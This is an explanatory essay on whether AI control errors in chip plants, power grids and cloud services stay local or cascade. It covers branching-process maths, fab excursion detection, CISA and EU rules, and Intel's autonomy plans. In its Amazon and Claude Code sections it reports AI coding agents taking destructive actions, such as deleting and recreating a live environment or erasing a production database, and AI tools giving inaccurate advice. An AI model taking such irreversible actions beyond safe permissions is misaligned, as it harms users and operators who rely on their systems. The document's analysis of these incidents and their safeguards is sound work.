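# Would AI-driven failures in chip plants and infrastructure stay isolated or become systemic?

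## What separates an isolated failure from a systemic one?

Chip plants, power grids and cloud computing services depend on automatic control, and AI systems handle a growing share of it. They tune machines, schedule work and predict when equipment will need repair. Like any controller, an AI system will sometimes be wrong. The harm from an error depends partly on the AI and partly on the industries around it, which rely on one another for parts, power and computing.

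Suppose that after every batch, an AI controller in a chip plant adjusts an etching tool, a machine that removes thin layers of material from silicon wafers. Technicians replace a worn part in the tool, but the controller's model is still based on data from before the repair. The model's predictions are now slightly off, so the controller sets the etching time a little too long.

An AI-driven fault in a chip plant may stay local. Engineers catch the error in a measurement a few steps later, scrap some wafers, and reset the tool, and customers never notice. But the fault could also compound. Many more wafers pass through before anyone finds the damage, the same software makes the same error at other plants, and customers run short, including some who make the equipment that chip plants and power companies need for repairs. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has sketched a scenario of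 this kind. Both outcomes are plausible, and choosing between them requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

### Fabs, operational technology and degrees of autonomy

A chip plant, or fab, processes silicon wafers through hundreds of steps. The wafers return to the same machines repeatedly, with random delays and breakdowns on the way. Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, point out that the effect of choosing which batch a machine processes next may become visible only after a long chain of later actions. They find that the plant's overall performance gives a readable signal only over stretches of thousands of such decisions. A wrong machine setting can have a similar lag if the defect shows up only in a later test.

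The equipment that runs a fab is operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Power-station controls and building fire systems are other examples. Nine security agencies from seven countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for the people who operate such systems.

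How long the etching error lasts depends first on what the AI is allowed to do. An AI system that *advises* recommends a setting to an engineer, who decides whether to apply it. If it *acts with approval*, it prepares the change, which takes effect once she accepts it. If it *acts alone*, it writes new settings to the tool, usually within fixed limits, and people see the results afterwards. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises operators to limit such control unless a human is in the loop.

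Human approval can stop being a real check, though, because an engineer who has accepted five hundred good recommendations may accept the next one without reading it. The AI may then be making the decisions in practice, even though the plant's records show that a person approved them. CISA warns that relying on AI can reduce both people's attention and the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

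### Three levels of failure

An *incident* affects one site, which recovers with its own staff, spares and stock. The badly etched wafers are an incident even if they cost millions. A *sector disruption* begins when customers have to stop production too, as when a car maker idles an assembly line because its controller chips have not arrived. *Systemic industrial failure* is a loss of output across several industries that outlasts their buffers (the stock, spare capacity and time that absorb a disruption) and makes it harder to repair what failed.

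The condition about repair matters because size alone does not make a failure systemic. The August 2003 blackout in northeastern America disconnected 61,800 megawatts in an area of 50 million people, according to the power-system researchers Dobson and Carreras. But transmission equipment rarely breaks in a blackout. *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) explains that protective devices routinely take it out of service for a time, and operators can switch an intact line back on. A failure that destroyed far fewer machines than a blackout disconnects could be worse if the factory that makes the replacements had stopped because it needed those same machines.

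### Cascades and common causes

A fault can reach the higher levels by two routes. In a *cascade*, one failure causes the next. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* describes such a cascade in Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm disrupted natural gas production and the trouble spread to gas-fired power generation, then to the wider grid, and then to the water system and the petrochemical industry.

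In a *common-cause failure*, several units fail together because they share a fault, and none of them causes the others to fail. For example, two backup generators might draw on one tank of contaminated fuel. Suppose each generator fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If one in ten of each generator's failures comes from the shared tank, both fail about once in 1,000. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, notes that such failures make redundancy less effective.

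The car industry's safety standard, as summarized in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, defines common-cause failures as dependent failures that are not cascading, but a real event can involve both kinds. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) describes a classification by the researcher Peerenboom that uses a severe storm as its example of a common cause, and the Texas storm fits that description. Any gas well and power station that the cold disabled separately shared a cause, but any power station that stopped for lack of gas was part of a cascade. Peerenboom's classification also includes escalating failures, in which one disruption worsens an unrelated one, as when a flooded road keeps repair crews from reaching a broken substation.

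The routes are still worth separating because different defences work against them. Stockpiles can interrupt a cascade, but they help much less when the same faulty update reaches the etching tools of ten fabs on one night, because the failure didn't have to spread from one fab to the next. Operators need differences between sites to protect against that kind of failure, such as software from another vendor or updates on different days.

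### The propagation ratio

For cascades, one number summarises the tendency to spread. The propagation ratio, R, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. Those R failures cause R × R more on average, and so on, so the expected total, counting the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), for R below 1.

If each failure causes an average of R = 0.5 further failures, the average total is 2, counting the first. At R = 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Dobson and colleagues took this mathematics from the study of branching processes and applied it to power grids. Epidemiologists use the same formula. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives it as the mean size of an outbreak and compares a pathogen at R = 0.1 with one at 0.9. Neither can sustain an epidemic, but the formula gives a mean of about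 1.1 cases per outbreak at R = 0.1 and 10 at R = 0.9.

The average total number of failures rises much faster as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.14 of a failure, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. In the version of the model that Dobson and colleagues use, the chance that a first failure causes no others is e^(−R), which is 41% at R = 0.9 and 37% at R = 0.99. More than a third of first failures therefore cause no others even when the average cascade involves a hundred failures, so a run of harmless incidents is weak evidence that R is low.

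The formula no longer applies when R is 1 or more. Some cascades still die out by chance, and others grow until little is left to fail. When R is exactly 1, large cascades are rare, but a total of 1,000 failures is only about a thousand times less likely than a total of 10. If costs rise faster than the number of failures, as Dobson and colleagues think they may in blackouts, large cascades can account for more of the overall risk than small ones.

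All of this assumes that each failure spreads independently of the others, with the same R throughout. Dobson and colleagues call independence a plausible approximation for a system with many components, but actual outages depart from the simple model. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) analysed 8,864 power-line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. It counted outages more than an hour apart as separate cascades, and outages more than a minute apart as successive stages of one cascade. Each outage led to 0.29 more on average, but this figure rose as cascades progressed, from 0.18 for the initial outages to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 in the next stages, before levelling off at about 0.75. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) explains that earlier outages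 weaken the system and make further ones more likely.

The 6,254 initial outages grew to 8,864 in total, or 1.42 for each initial outage, and the formula gives 1.41 with the average R. These figures must agree, apart from rounding, because R here is the later outages divided by all outages. The spread of cascade sizes is a better test, and Dobson and Carreras matched it well using an R that rises from stage to stage.

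Large cascades can also be a concern even when the average is low. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) puts the average at 0.28, yet finds that cascading makes events of more than five outages about ten times as likely as the initial faults alone would. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) finds that most cascades stop at their first generation. It estimates from a fitted curve that cascades of ten or more generations make up 0.5% of all cascades and 3.7% of those during storms.

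During a storm, the timing of two outages cannot show whether the first line's failure overloaded the second or the same wind brought down both, so the measured R probably includes some common-cause failures. Ren and Dobson's model matches the number of failures, but they do not claim that each earlier outage caused the later ones. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) also notes that losing a large, heavily used line is likely to bring more outages than losing a small one, so a single R for a whole network averages over very unequal parts.

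A common cause raises the number of initial failures. If a shared fault stops five fabs at once and each failure causes an average of 0.5 more (R = 0.5), the expected total is 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 failures, compared with 2 if only one fab had failed initially.

### Buffers, substitutability and tight coupling

An industry's R can change. Suppose a fab has 20 customers, and a stoppage there gives each of them a 3% chance of stopping too. Then R is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, and if firms further along the chain are similar, the expected total is 2.5 stoppages, including the first. Now suppose the customers cut their stocks and the chance rises to 4.5%, a small change for any one customer. R becomes 0.9, and the expected total rises to 10.

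A buffer protects customers only until it runs out. Six weeks' stock of chips fully covers a two-week stoppage but not an eight-week one. R therefore depends on how long the first failure lasts, and so on the speed of repair. Substitutability is the extent to which other suppliers' output can replace what a lost supplier made. Unlike a buffer, it can protect a customer however long the stoppage lasts, provided that another supplier of an equivalent chip has spare capacity and has not failed from the same cause.

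Tight coupling, which means little time or slack between steps, is central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists its signs: processing cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. People can often improvise a delay or a substitute in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one designers must have provided it beforehand. Perrow adds that tight coupling is most dangerous in complex systems, where small failures interact in ways that nobody foresaw.

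His chart places power grids on the tightly coupled side and most manufacturing on the loosely coupled side. Fabs are harder to place. Their process steps follow a set sequence, and Yeganeh and colleagues have to build protection against wafer corrosion into their scheduling rules, which suggests that unfinished wafers cannot always wait. But finished chips can sit in a warehouse. It seems better to judge coupling link by link, since a fault might spread quickly inside a fab without spreading beyond it.

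AI could raise R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, by reducing spare capacity. Dobson and colleagues argue that R in a grid rises with load, from below 1 when the load is light to above 1 when every component is at its limit. Keeping R low therefore means giving up some throughput, which costs money, and a scheduler that aims for maximum throughput could raise R. Yeganeh and colleagues reward their AI controller for moving more wafers and keeping machines busy, and penalise idle time, even though idle machines provide spare capacity. CISA lists an "increased risk of cascading failure due to tighter coupling of actions" among the possible effects of unreliable AI in operational technology. How large the effect would be is an open question, and a good scheduler might also reroute work around a broken machine faster than people could.

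### Why accidents without AI matter

Few AI-run plants exist to observe. Yeganeh and colleagues write that reinforcement learning, in which software learns from feedback on its own decisions, has made limited practical progress in such systems, and they tested their controller in detailed simulations of industrial operations. Broader industry figures do not make up for this lack of evidence. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites an August 2026 analysis of AI in fabs by the consultancy McKinsey, but cautions that it reports estimates for particular uses and does not show how AI affects the throughput of a whole fab.

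Most of the evidence has to come from accidents in which AI played no part. Those accidents should be a good guide to what happens after a wrong setting, because an over-etched wafer is just as useless whether a person or a program chose the etching time, and the customer's stock runs out on the same day. They are a poorer guide to how often wrong settings will occur, how many sites will share the same one, and how soon anyone will notice.

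## What does AI control in fabs and infrastructure, and how has it failed so far?

In late 2026, AI in chip plants and infrastructure mostly predicts problems and recommends responses. Some programs also change settings without human approval, usually within narrow limits, and Intel plans to give its AI much more freedom by 2030. AI tools played some part in outages in two widely reported episodes at Amazon. The outages disrupted a cloud service and an online shop, and neither episode involved industrial equipment.

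### Tuning, scheduling and maintaining a fab

Fab engineers let software change machine settings long before the current wave of AI. In run-to-run control, a program adjusts a tool after each batch based on measurements of earlier batches, without needing approval if it stays within limits that engineers set. Many of these programs use simple formulas that few people would call AI. If an engineer replaces the formula with a machine-learning model, AI can then adjust recipes without approval, even though no one decided to give the software more authority.

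Fabs also automate scheduling, typically with fixed rules that rank the waiting batches. Schedulers that learn from experience are at an earlier stage. Yeganeh and colleagues, for example, tested theirs in simulation.

Intel's *From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026) describes AI software that monitors the water, cooling and exhaust systems in the company's fabs, forecasts failures and arranges repairs. Many chipmaking tools share these systems, so one fault can affect all of them. For example, Intel's purification plant must deliver water with less than 0.7 parts per billion of organic carbon. Dirtier water can halt lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on wafers.

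The software detects faults by combining several statistical tests into an anomaly index from 0 to 100. A score above 70 triggers an investigation, and one above 85 triggers an alert. Above 95, the software can act automatically, for example by creating a work order for a technician.

Its maintenance forecasts account for delivery times. If new resin for the water system takes 14 days to arrive, the software acts 21 days before the old resin's predicted failure, which leaves a margin of a week. If the resin wore out eight days earlier than predicted, it would fail before the replacement arrived, unless the plant kept a spare.

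Intel reports that it can now forecast the resin's condition 90 days ahead, up from 30, and that the false-positive rate has fallen by 82%. The company expects this to save about $7.5 million a year. It also reports that another system spots abnormal readings two to five days earlier than before, with a true-positive rate above 97% and a false-positive rate below 5%.

Even those rates could produce many false alarms. Suppose the system makes 1,000 checks and ten involve a real problem. It would catch nearly all ten, but a 5% false-positive rate would add about 50 false alarms, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. Intel's actual rate may be well below 5%. CISA warns that alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators, who may then make mistakes.

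How much Intel's AI may do alone is less clear. Bradley and colleagues write that people review its recommendations before they are carried out, and in their worked example a person must approve a work order drafted by an AI agent. But they also write that the software generates work orders automatically once a part's predicted remaining life crosses a threshold, and they credit "autonomous work order generation" with cutting technicians' workload by 15–20%. Whether a person must approve the AI's decisions may depend on the kind of work.

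A needless work order only wastes a technician's time, but the agents can also reach the plant's supervisory control system, which adjusts valves and equipment settings. Intel requires human approval for high-risk actions there, including chemical, electrical and environmental ones. For non-critical processes, action can follow sensing within milliseconds, too quickly for anyone to approve each step. Intel's AI therefore seems to advise on some tasks, act with approval on others and act alone on a few.

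Most of the measured benefits come from prediction, and the more autonomous uses are still planned. Intel launched pilot projects in predictive maintenance in 2024–2025, and from 2026 it is adding agents that coordinate the models and act on their output. In 2027 and 2028 it wants agents for energy, water and safety to work together. By 2030 it aims for "lights-out" facilities that largely run themselves, with some human oversight. Intel also designs its agents so that staff can copy them to other sites with minimal retraining, so flawed models would spread quickly along with good ones.

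Intel's paper is the company's account of its own success and describes no failures. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which together make most of the world's advanced processors and memory chips, may give AI more or less freedom than Intel does.

### Power grids and cloud services

CISA sorts the uses of AI in infrastructure by how close they are to physical equipment, though its list mixes established uses with potential ones. Some modern controllers, which regulate a single machine or process, run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. AI can act alone at this level because local controllers work automatically. Other models analyse data from a production line or a whole site. These mostly advise operators, by flagging early signs of trouble or predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Large language models typically work in business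 networks, often on data that the operator has exported from the control system.

In power grids, AI forecasts demand, and equipment vendors have begun to build in models that predict the grid's frequency. These forecasts can affect which power stations run, even though they are only advice. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples for interpreting EU law on AI, describes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for example for each 15-minute period. A person supervises the system, and it gives no commands, but a malfunction could mislead grid planners and electricity traders into poor dispatch decisions. The Commission accepts that this could affect the grid's stability.

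Some cloud engineers let AI agents change live systems. Amazon's Kiro, an AI coding agent, can carry out a series of actions on its own. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* said that Kiro requests authorization before each action by default, but that users configure which actions it can take. Kiro could therefore need approval for an action when one engineer uses it but not when another does. An inventory of which companies use which AI tools would not show this difference.

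### What CISA and the EU allow

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 is not legally binding. Its firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. These models can produce plausible but false information that an operator might act on.

For other kinds of AI, the guidance mostly sets conditions. Operators should first check whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should test it away from live equipment where possible, and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when it fails. They should also train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as temperature or vibration readings. Vendors increasingly build AI into industrial devices, so CISA advises customers to negotiate the right to switch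 the AI off and to be warned if the vendor discovers that it may give bad advice.

CISA also encourages operators to send data from the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. Intel's design seems to allow a closer connection. Its higher-level agents run in the company's IT cloud, and the system gives agents a route to the controls for valves and equipment settings, with human approval for the riskier actions.

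Planners can easily overlook part of the risk. In a fictional example in the guidance, an operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only operational risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. It would usually be worse if the AI missed a failing generator. If the operator had cut back on routine inspections because it trusted the AI, staff might not notice the problem until they needed the generator.

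The EU has binding rules on AI, but it has postponed those most relevant to critical infrastructure. Its AI Act places extra duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, and for critical infrastructure those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay on 29 June, according to its *Timeline*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already covers.

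Even then, the duties will cover only some of the AI that infrastructure operators use. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under draft guidelines, a system must be a "safety component" and meet further conditions to count as high-risk infrastructure AI. The European Commission would include an AI fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre and an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network. It would leave out demand forecasting for electricity grids and predictive maintenance for gas pipelines. It would also leave out the system that forecasts grid imbalances, because it sees no direct link between that system and potential harm.

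This test suits accidents at one site better than accidents that spread. Most of the harm in a large cascade is indirect, so a rule that requires a direct link could exempt some of the AI systems that matter most for systemic failure.

The boundary is also hard to apply. In the Commission's examples, AI that detects anomalies in grid data counts as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check. The final guidelines may clarify the difference. The Commission has promised them by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*.

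The infrastructure category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chip plants. An AI system that tunes etching tools would fall outside it, although the rules for AI embedded in regulated products might cover some of a fab's machines.

### The Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

The first Amazon case became public in early 2026, when the Financial Times reported a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. The outage affected Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, engineers had allowed the AI agent Kiro to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve a problem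 without human intervention, and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that determines what someone can change. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said that the interruption was brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions and leaving computing, storage and databases untouched, and that no customer inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

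Both sides agree that Cost Explorer failed in a single region, which GeekWire places in mainland China. They also seem to agree that an AI tool was involved, since Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called its involvement a "coincidence". The duration is less certain, because the 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources and Amazon's rebuttal doesn't include one.

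There is also little dispute that peer review was the missing safeguard. A second engineer might have noticed that the permissions were too broad. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. But The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for AI agents.

If the newspaper's sources are right about what Kiro did, the outage probably required both the broad permissions and the agent's decision. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and an engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a less drastic repair. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but we cannot tell from one outage how often people would make it compared with AI agents.

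The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding assistant, Q Developer, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon's denial therefore left open whether an AI tool had contributed to the outage.

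*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar accident with a different company's agent. Alexey Grigorev, an independent engineer, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live site from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev later recovered the data with help from AWS. He concluded that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes.

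### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one of them, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account information for six hours.

According to internal Amazon documents reported by Business Insider and relayed by NDTV, the checkout page showed wrong delivery times on 2 March, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents list Amazon's AI tool, Q, as one of the triggers. In an outage on 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many. According to the documents, the cause was a change that someone deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

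Amazon reviewed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. A briefing document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents that began in the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* reports that the document also described the incidents as having a "high blast radius", meaning that damage spread far beyond the original fault.

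In its second rebuttal, Amazon said that the outages were unrelated to one another and that only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. None of the outages involved AI-written code, and none affected AWS. Amazon described the cause of that one outage as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have.

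Amazon and its critics agree that the shop failed several times and that bad advice from an AI tool contributed at least once. They disagree about whether AI also contributed to the longer run of incidents. AI is not part of the reported explanation for the largest outage, so the 6.3 million lost orders should not count as damage from AI.

"Unrelated to AI" is a strange description of an error that began with an AI tool's advice. Amazon could argue that an engineer who read the outdated wiki directly might have made the same mistake. But a wiki page often shows when it was last edited, and a confident answer from an AI tool may hide the age of its information.

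Amazon's response suggests that it found its checks on software changes too weak. It began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on those systems must document their changes before deployment, get two people to review them and pass automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction", which slows changes to reduce failures. Amazon denied reports that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior approval for every AI-assisted change, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*.

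In March the AI only gave advice, while in December, according to the Financial Times, an agent made the change itself. Yet if the AI-related outage in March was the one on 2 March, as the internal documents suggest, the advice did far more harm. Human approval gives someone a chance to catch an error, but the damage also depends on what the affected system does. The checkout of a large shop matters more to most people than a tool that displays cloud bills.

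Both cases were incidents, not sector disruptions. Merchants lost sales in March, but there is no sign that other companies had to stop production.

### How far the evidence goes

Software failures are a limited guide to physical ones. Engineers can often rebuild a deleted environment from backups within hours, but they cannot restore a wafer after a tool has etched away too much material. Physical equipment also limits how far damage spreads. A badly tuned etching tool can ruin only the wafers that pass through it, while a bad software change can reach millions of shoppers within minutes.

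AI has also had few opportunities to cause a serious industrial accident, because it has rarely acted alone on important equipment. Suppose 20 plants each let an AI system run important equipment alone for a year, and none has a serious accident. If the true rate were 0.15 accidents per plant per year, the chance of this would be e^(−0.15 × 20) = e^(−3), or about 5%. The record would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 0.15, but not that it is low enough. At a rate of 0.10, the chance of no accidents at all 20 plants would be about 14%, and 300 such plants would average 30 serious accidents a year. If all 20 plants used copies of the same model, their record would be even weaker evidence, because they could all share a flaw that had not yet caused an accident.

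Companies also choose which failures to publicize. Amazon reviews its outages internally but publishes a full post-mortem for only about one AWS incident a year, according to The Stack. Chip makers guard yield data closely, so a batch ruined by an AI controller could easily stay secret.

Small failures that involve AI may also be over-represented in the news, even as many others stay hidden. The Cost Explorer story spent seven hours at the top of the news aggregator Techmeme, according to GeekWire. A similar outage of a billing tool in one region would probably have attracted little attention if nobody had mentioned AI.

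Public databases of AI incidents have the same problems because they rely heavily on press reports. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an automatically generated entry, attributes outages in both the shop and AWS to inadequate review of AI-generated code. Amazon denies that the March outages involved AI-written code or affected AWS, but the entry's summary does not mention the dispute. For the December case, the AI Incident Database lists an article from The Verge that relies on the Financial Times. A researcher who counted each article or entry as separate evidence would count the same few anonymous sources several times.

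The dispute over blame makes even a complete list hard to interpret. A company that records an outage as user error whenever a person granted the AI its permissions or followed its advice will count almost no AI failures, while one that blames AI whenever an AI tool was present will include many outages that would have happened anyway.

AI could also contribute to outages without appearing in the explanation. NDTV reports that AI has let Amazon's engineers ship more code, which has caused problems for the usual review process. If one change in 10,000 causes an outage, doubling the number of changes would double the number of outages, even if AI-assisted changes are no riskier than others. Overloaded reviewers might also miss more errors in human-written code, and Amazon could then truthfully report that those outages involved no AI-written code. But Amazon also announced about 30,000 corporate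 job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Roytburg, so a rise in outages could have other causes.

Comparing failure rates would be more useful than arguing over individual cases. Nolan reports that CodeRabbit, a code-review company, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. But many such issues never cause an outage, and CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in finding them. To make a similar comparison for a fab or a power grid, researchers would need to know how many changes AI systems and people each made to comparable equipment, how many of those changes caused a failure, and how far each failure spread.

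## How does a fault spread inside a chip plant?

A fault spreads through a chip plant mainly on the wafers. An etching tool with a wrong setting passes the error on with each wafer it processes, without harming the machine beside it. The plant then keeps spending time and materials on wafers that may already be worthless. The damage depends on how many wafers pass through the tool before someone finds and contains the fault, and AI can shorten or lengthen the delay.

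### Small errors over a thousand steps

Making a modern chip leaves little room for error at any one step. A leading-edge process can easily exceed 1,000 steps, including measurements (Keith, Anvar and Arturo, 2024, *Comparison Study to Evaluate the Relationship between Equipment Uptime Variability Metrics*). Yield, the share of chips that come out usable, is roughly the product of every step's success rate. If each of 1,000 steps leaves 99.9% of the chips intact, only about 37% survive. At 99.99% per step, about 90% survive.

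The same arithmetic limits the harm from one bad step. If the success rate of a single etching step falls from 99.99% to 99%, the overall yield drops by less than one percentage point. It is worse if the error repeats, as it can when one controller runs similar tools all over the fab. Suppose a flawed controller lowers the success rate at 100 of the 1,000 steps from 99.99% to 99.9%. Yield falls from about 90% to 83%, though each step on its own still looks nearly perfect. (This assumes that defects from different steps are unrelated. In practice they often land on the same chips, which leaves more good ones.)

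Price and Sutherland, who worked for the inspection-equipment maker KLA-Tencor, modelled a similar case in a 1,000-step process with a 90% yield. They added ten small excursions at once, an excursion being a stretch of production in which a process has left its permitted range. Each excursion reduced yield by 2%, and the average yield fell to about 80%. They warn that engineers can mistake this loss for a weakness in the process itself and spend months on experiments to improve it, when the cause is a dozen tools that keep drifting in and out of range.

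### How many wafers a hidden fault reaches

A simple product gives the number of wafers that a fault touches:

wafers exposed = wafers per hour × hours until containment × number of tools sharing the fault

If an etching tool processes 20 wafers an hour and a fault lasts 12 hours, the fault affects 240 wafers. If ten such tools run the same faulty controller for as long, it affects 2,400. Not every exposed wafer is ruined, but the fab has to treat them all as suspect.

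A fault can expose more wafers after an inspection detects it than before, because production may continue while engineers look for the source. *Optimized Management of Excursions in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Nduhura-Munga, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which a lot, a batch of 25 wafers that travel together, goes through polishing, lithography and etching. The lot leaves the polishing tool's queue at 11:00, and an inspection at 15:00 finds defects. The polishing tool handles one lot an hour, so at least four lots are already suspect, but the inspection doesn't show which of the three tools caused the defects. If engineers need another ten hours to find out and production continues, ten more lots become suspect, bringing the total to 14 lots, or 350 wafers.

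AI could do a lot of good here. Nduhura-Munga and colleagues built a prototype for STMicroelectronics' plant in Crolles, France, that counts the wafers each tool has processed since it last passed a check, so that engineers can quickly rule tools out and list the suspect lots. Software that found the faulty tool in minutes would keep the exposure in their example close to the original 100 wafers.

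Small faults take longer to notice than large ones. According to Price and Sutherland of KLA, fabs almost always catch catastrophic excursions quickly, while small ones sometimes last for weeks and expose hundreds or thousands of lots. In their example, a good inspection strategy finds a small excursion after an average of 2.5 lots (roughly 60 wafers), while a weak strategy takes about 40 lots (1,000 wafers). KLA profits when fabs buy more inspection equipment, but basic statistics also support the claim that small faults take longer to detect.

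A common rule raises an alarm when a measurement falls more than three standard deviations from its normal average. A fault that shifts the process by three standard deviations will trigger the alarm on half of the measurements, but a shift of one standard deviation will trigger it on only about 1 in 44. At that rate, a fab that takes one measurement from every fourth lot would process about 175 lots, or 4,400 wafers, before the first alarm. Fabs can catch small shifts sooner by checking for long runs of readings on one side of the average, but small shifts remain harder to detect than large ones. Engineers who let AI adjust a tool usually cap how far it can move the settings, so its mistakes will probably tend to be small.

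Sharing a controller doesn't always multiply the loss. If the fab measures one wafer in 50, picked at random from all ten tools, it will measure a bad wafer ten times sooner when all ten tools are faulty than when only one is, so the total number exposed is about the same. The loss is ten times larger when the delay before detection is fixed, for instance because the defect stays invisible until an inspection 12 hours later. A shared fault can also be harder to notice, because engineers often recognize a bad tool by how its wafers differ from those of its neighbours, and there is no difference to see if all ten tools drift together.

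### When the controller makes the error worse

Run-to-run control normally shrinks errors from one batch to the next. Ai, Wong and Jang (2015), in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, set out the standard method. Let u be the setting, such as the etching time, y the measured result, such as the depth of a trench, and T the target. The controller's model contains a number b for the tool's response, for example one nanometre of depth per second. After run t, the controller updates an estimate, a, of whatever part of the result the setting does not explain:

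a(t) = L(y(t) − b u(t)) + (1 − L) a(t−1)

It then chooses the next setting so that the model predicts a result on target:

u(t+1) = (T − a(t))/b

L is a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much the latest measurement counts. Suppose the target is 100 nanometres, b is correct, L is 0.5, and wear in the tool suddenly makes every trench 4 nanometres too deep. The first trench is 104 nanometres deep. The controller treats half of the error as lasting and shortens the etch by two seconds, so the next trench is 102 nanometres deep. The one after that is 101, and later trenches get steadily closer to 100.

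Now let B be the tool's true response, which may differ from b. Substituting one equation into the other shows that, after a lasting change like this one, each run multiplies the error by 1 − L(B/b). The error dies away only if

|1 − L(B/b)| < 1

With an accurate model and L = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5, as in the example. If the tool responds five times as strongly as the model predicts, so that B/b = 5, the multiplier is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Each run then increases the error by half and changes its sign. A trench that is 4 nanometres too deep is followed by one that is 6 too shallow, then 9 too deep, then 13.5 too shallow. After six runs the error is more than 11 times its original size, even though the controller has followed its formula correctly.

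With L = 0.5, the method tolerates up to a fourfold mismatch, and ordinary wear would rarely change a tool that much. A fivefold mismatch might come from a number in the wrong unit or a model copied from a different kind of tool. The controller overcorrects when b is too small, while a b that is too large only makes it correct too slowly. Ai and colleagues cite an early analysis by Ingolfsson and Sachs, who found that the model's response "must not be too small" relative to the true one.

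Late measurements reduce the margin. Ai and colleagues write that fabs make nearly all measurements away from the tool, and that these are often slow, inconsistent or skipped. When L = 0.5, the largest tolerable mismatch is 4 for prompt results. According to their equation for delayed measurements, it falls to 3 if each result arrives one run late and to about 2.6 if each arrives two runs late. Engineers can recover some of the margin by lowering L, but the controller then takes longer to correct real changes.

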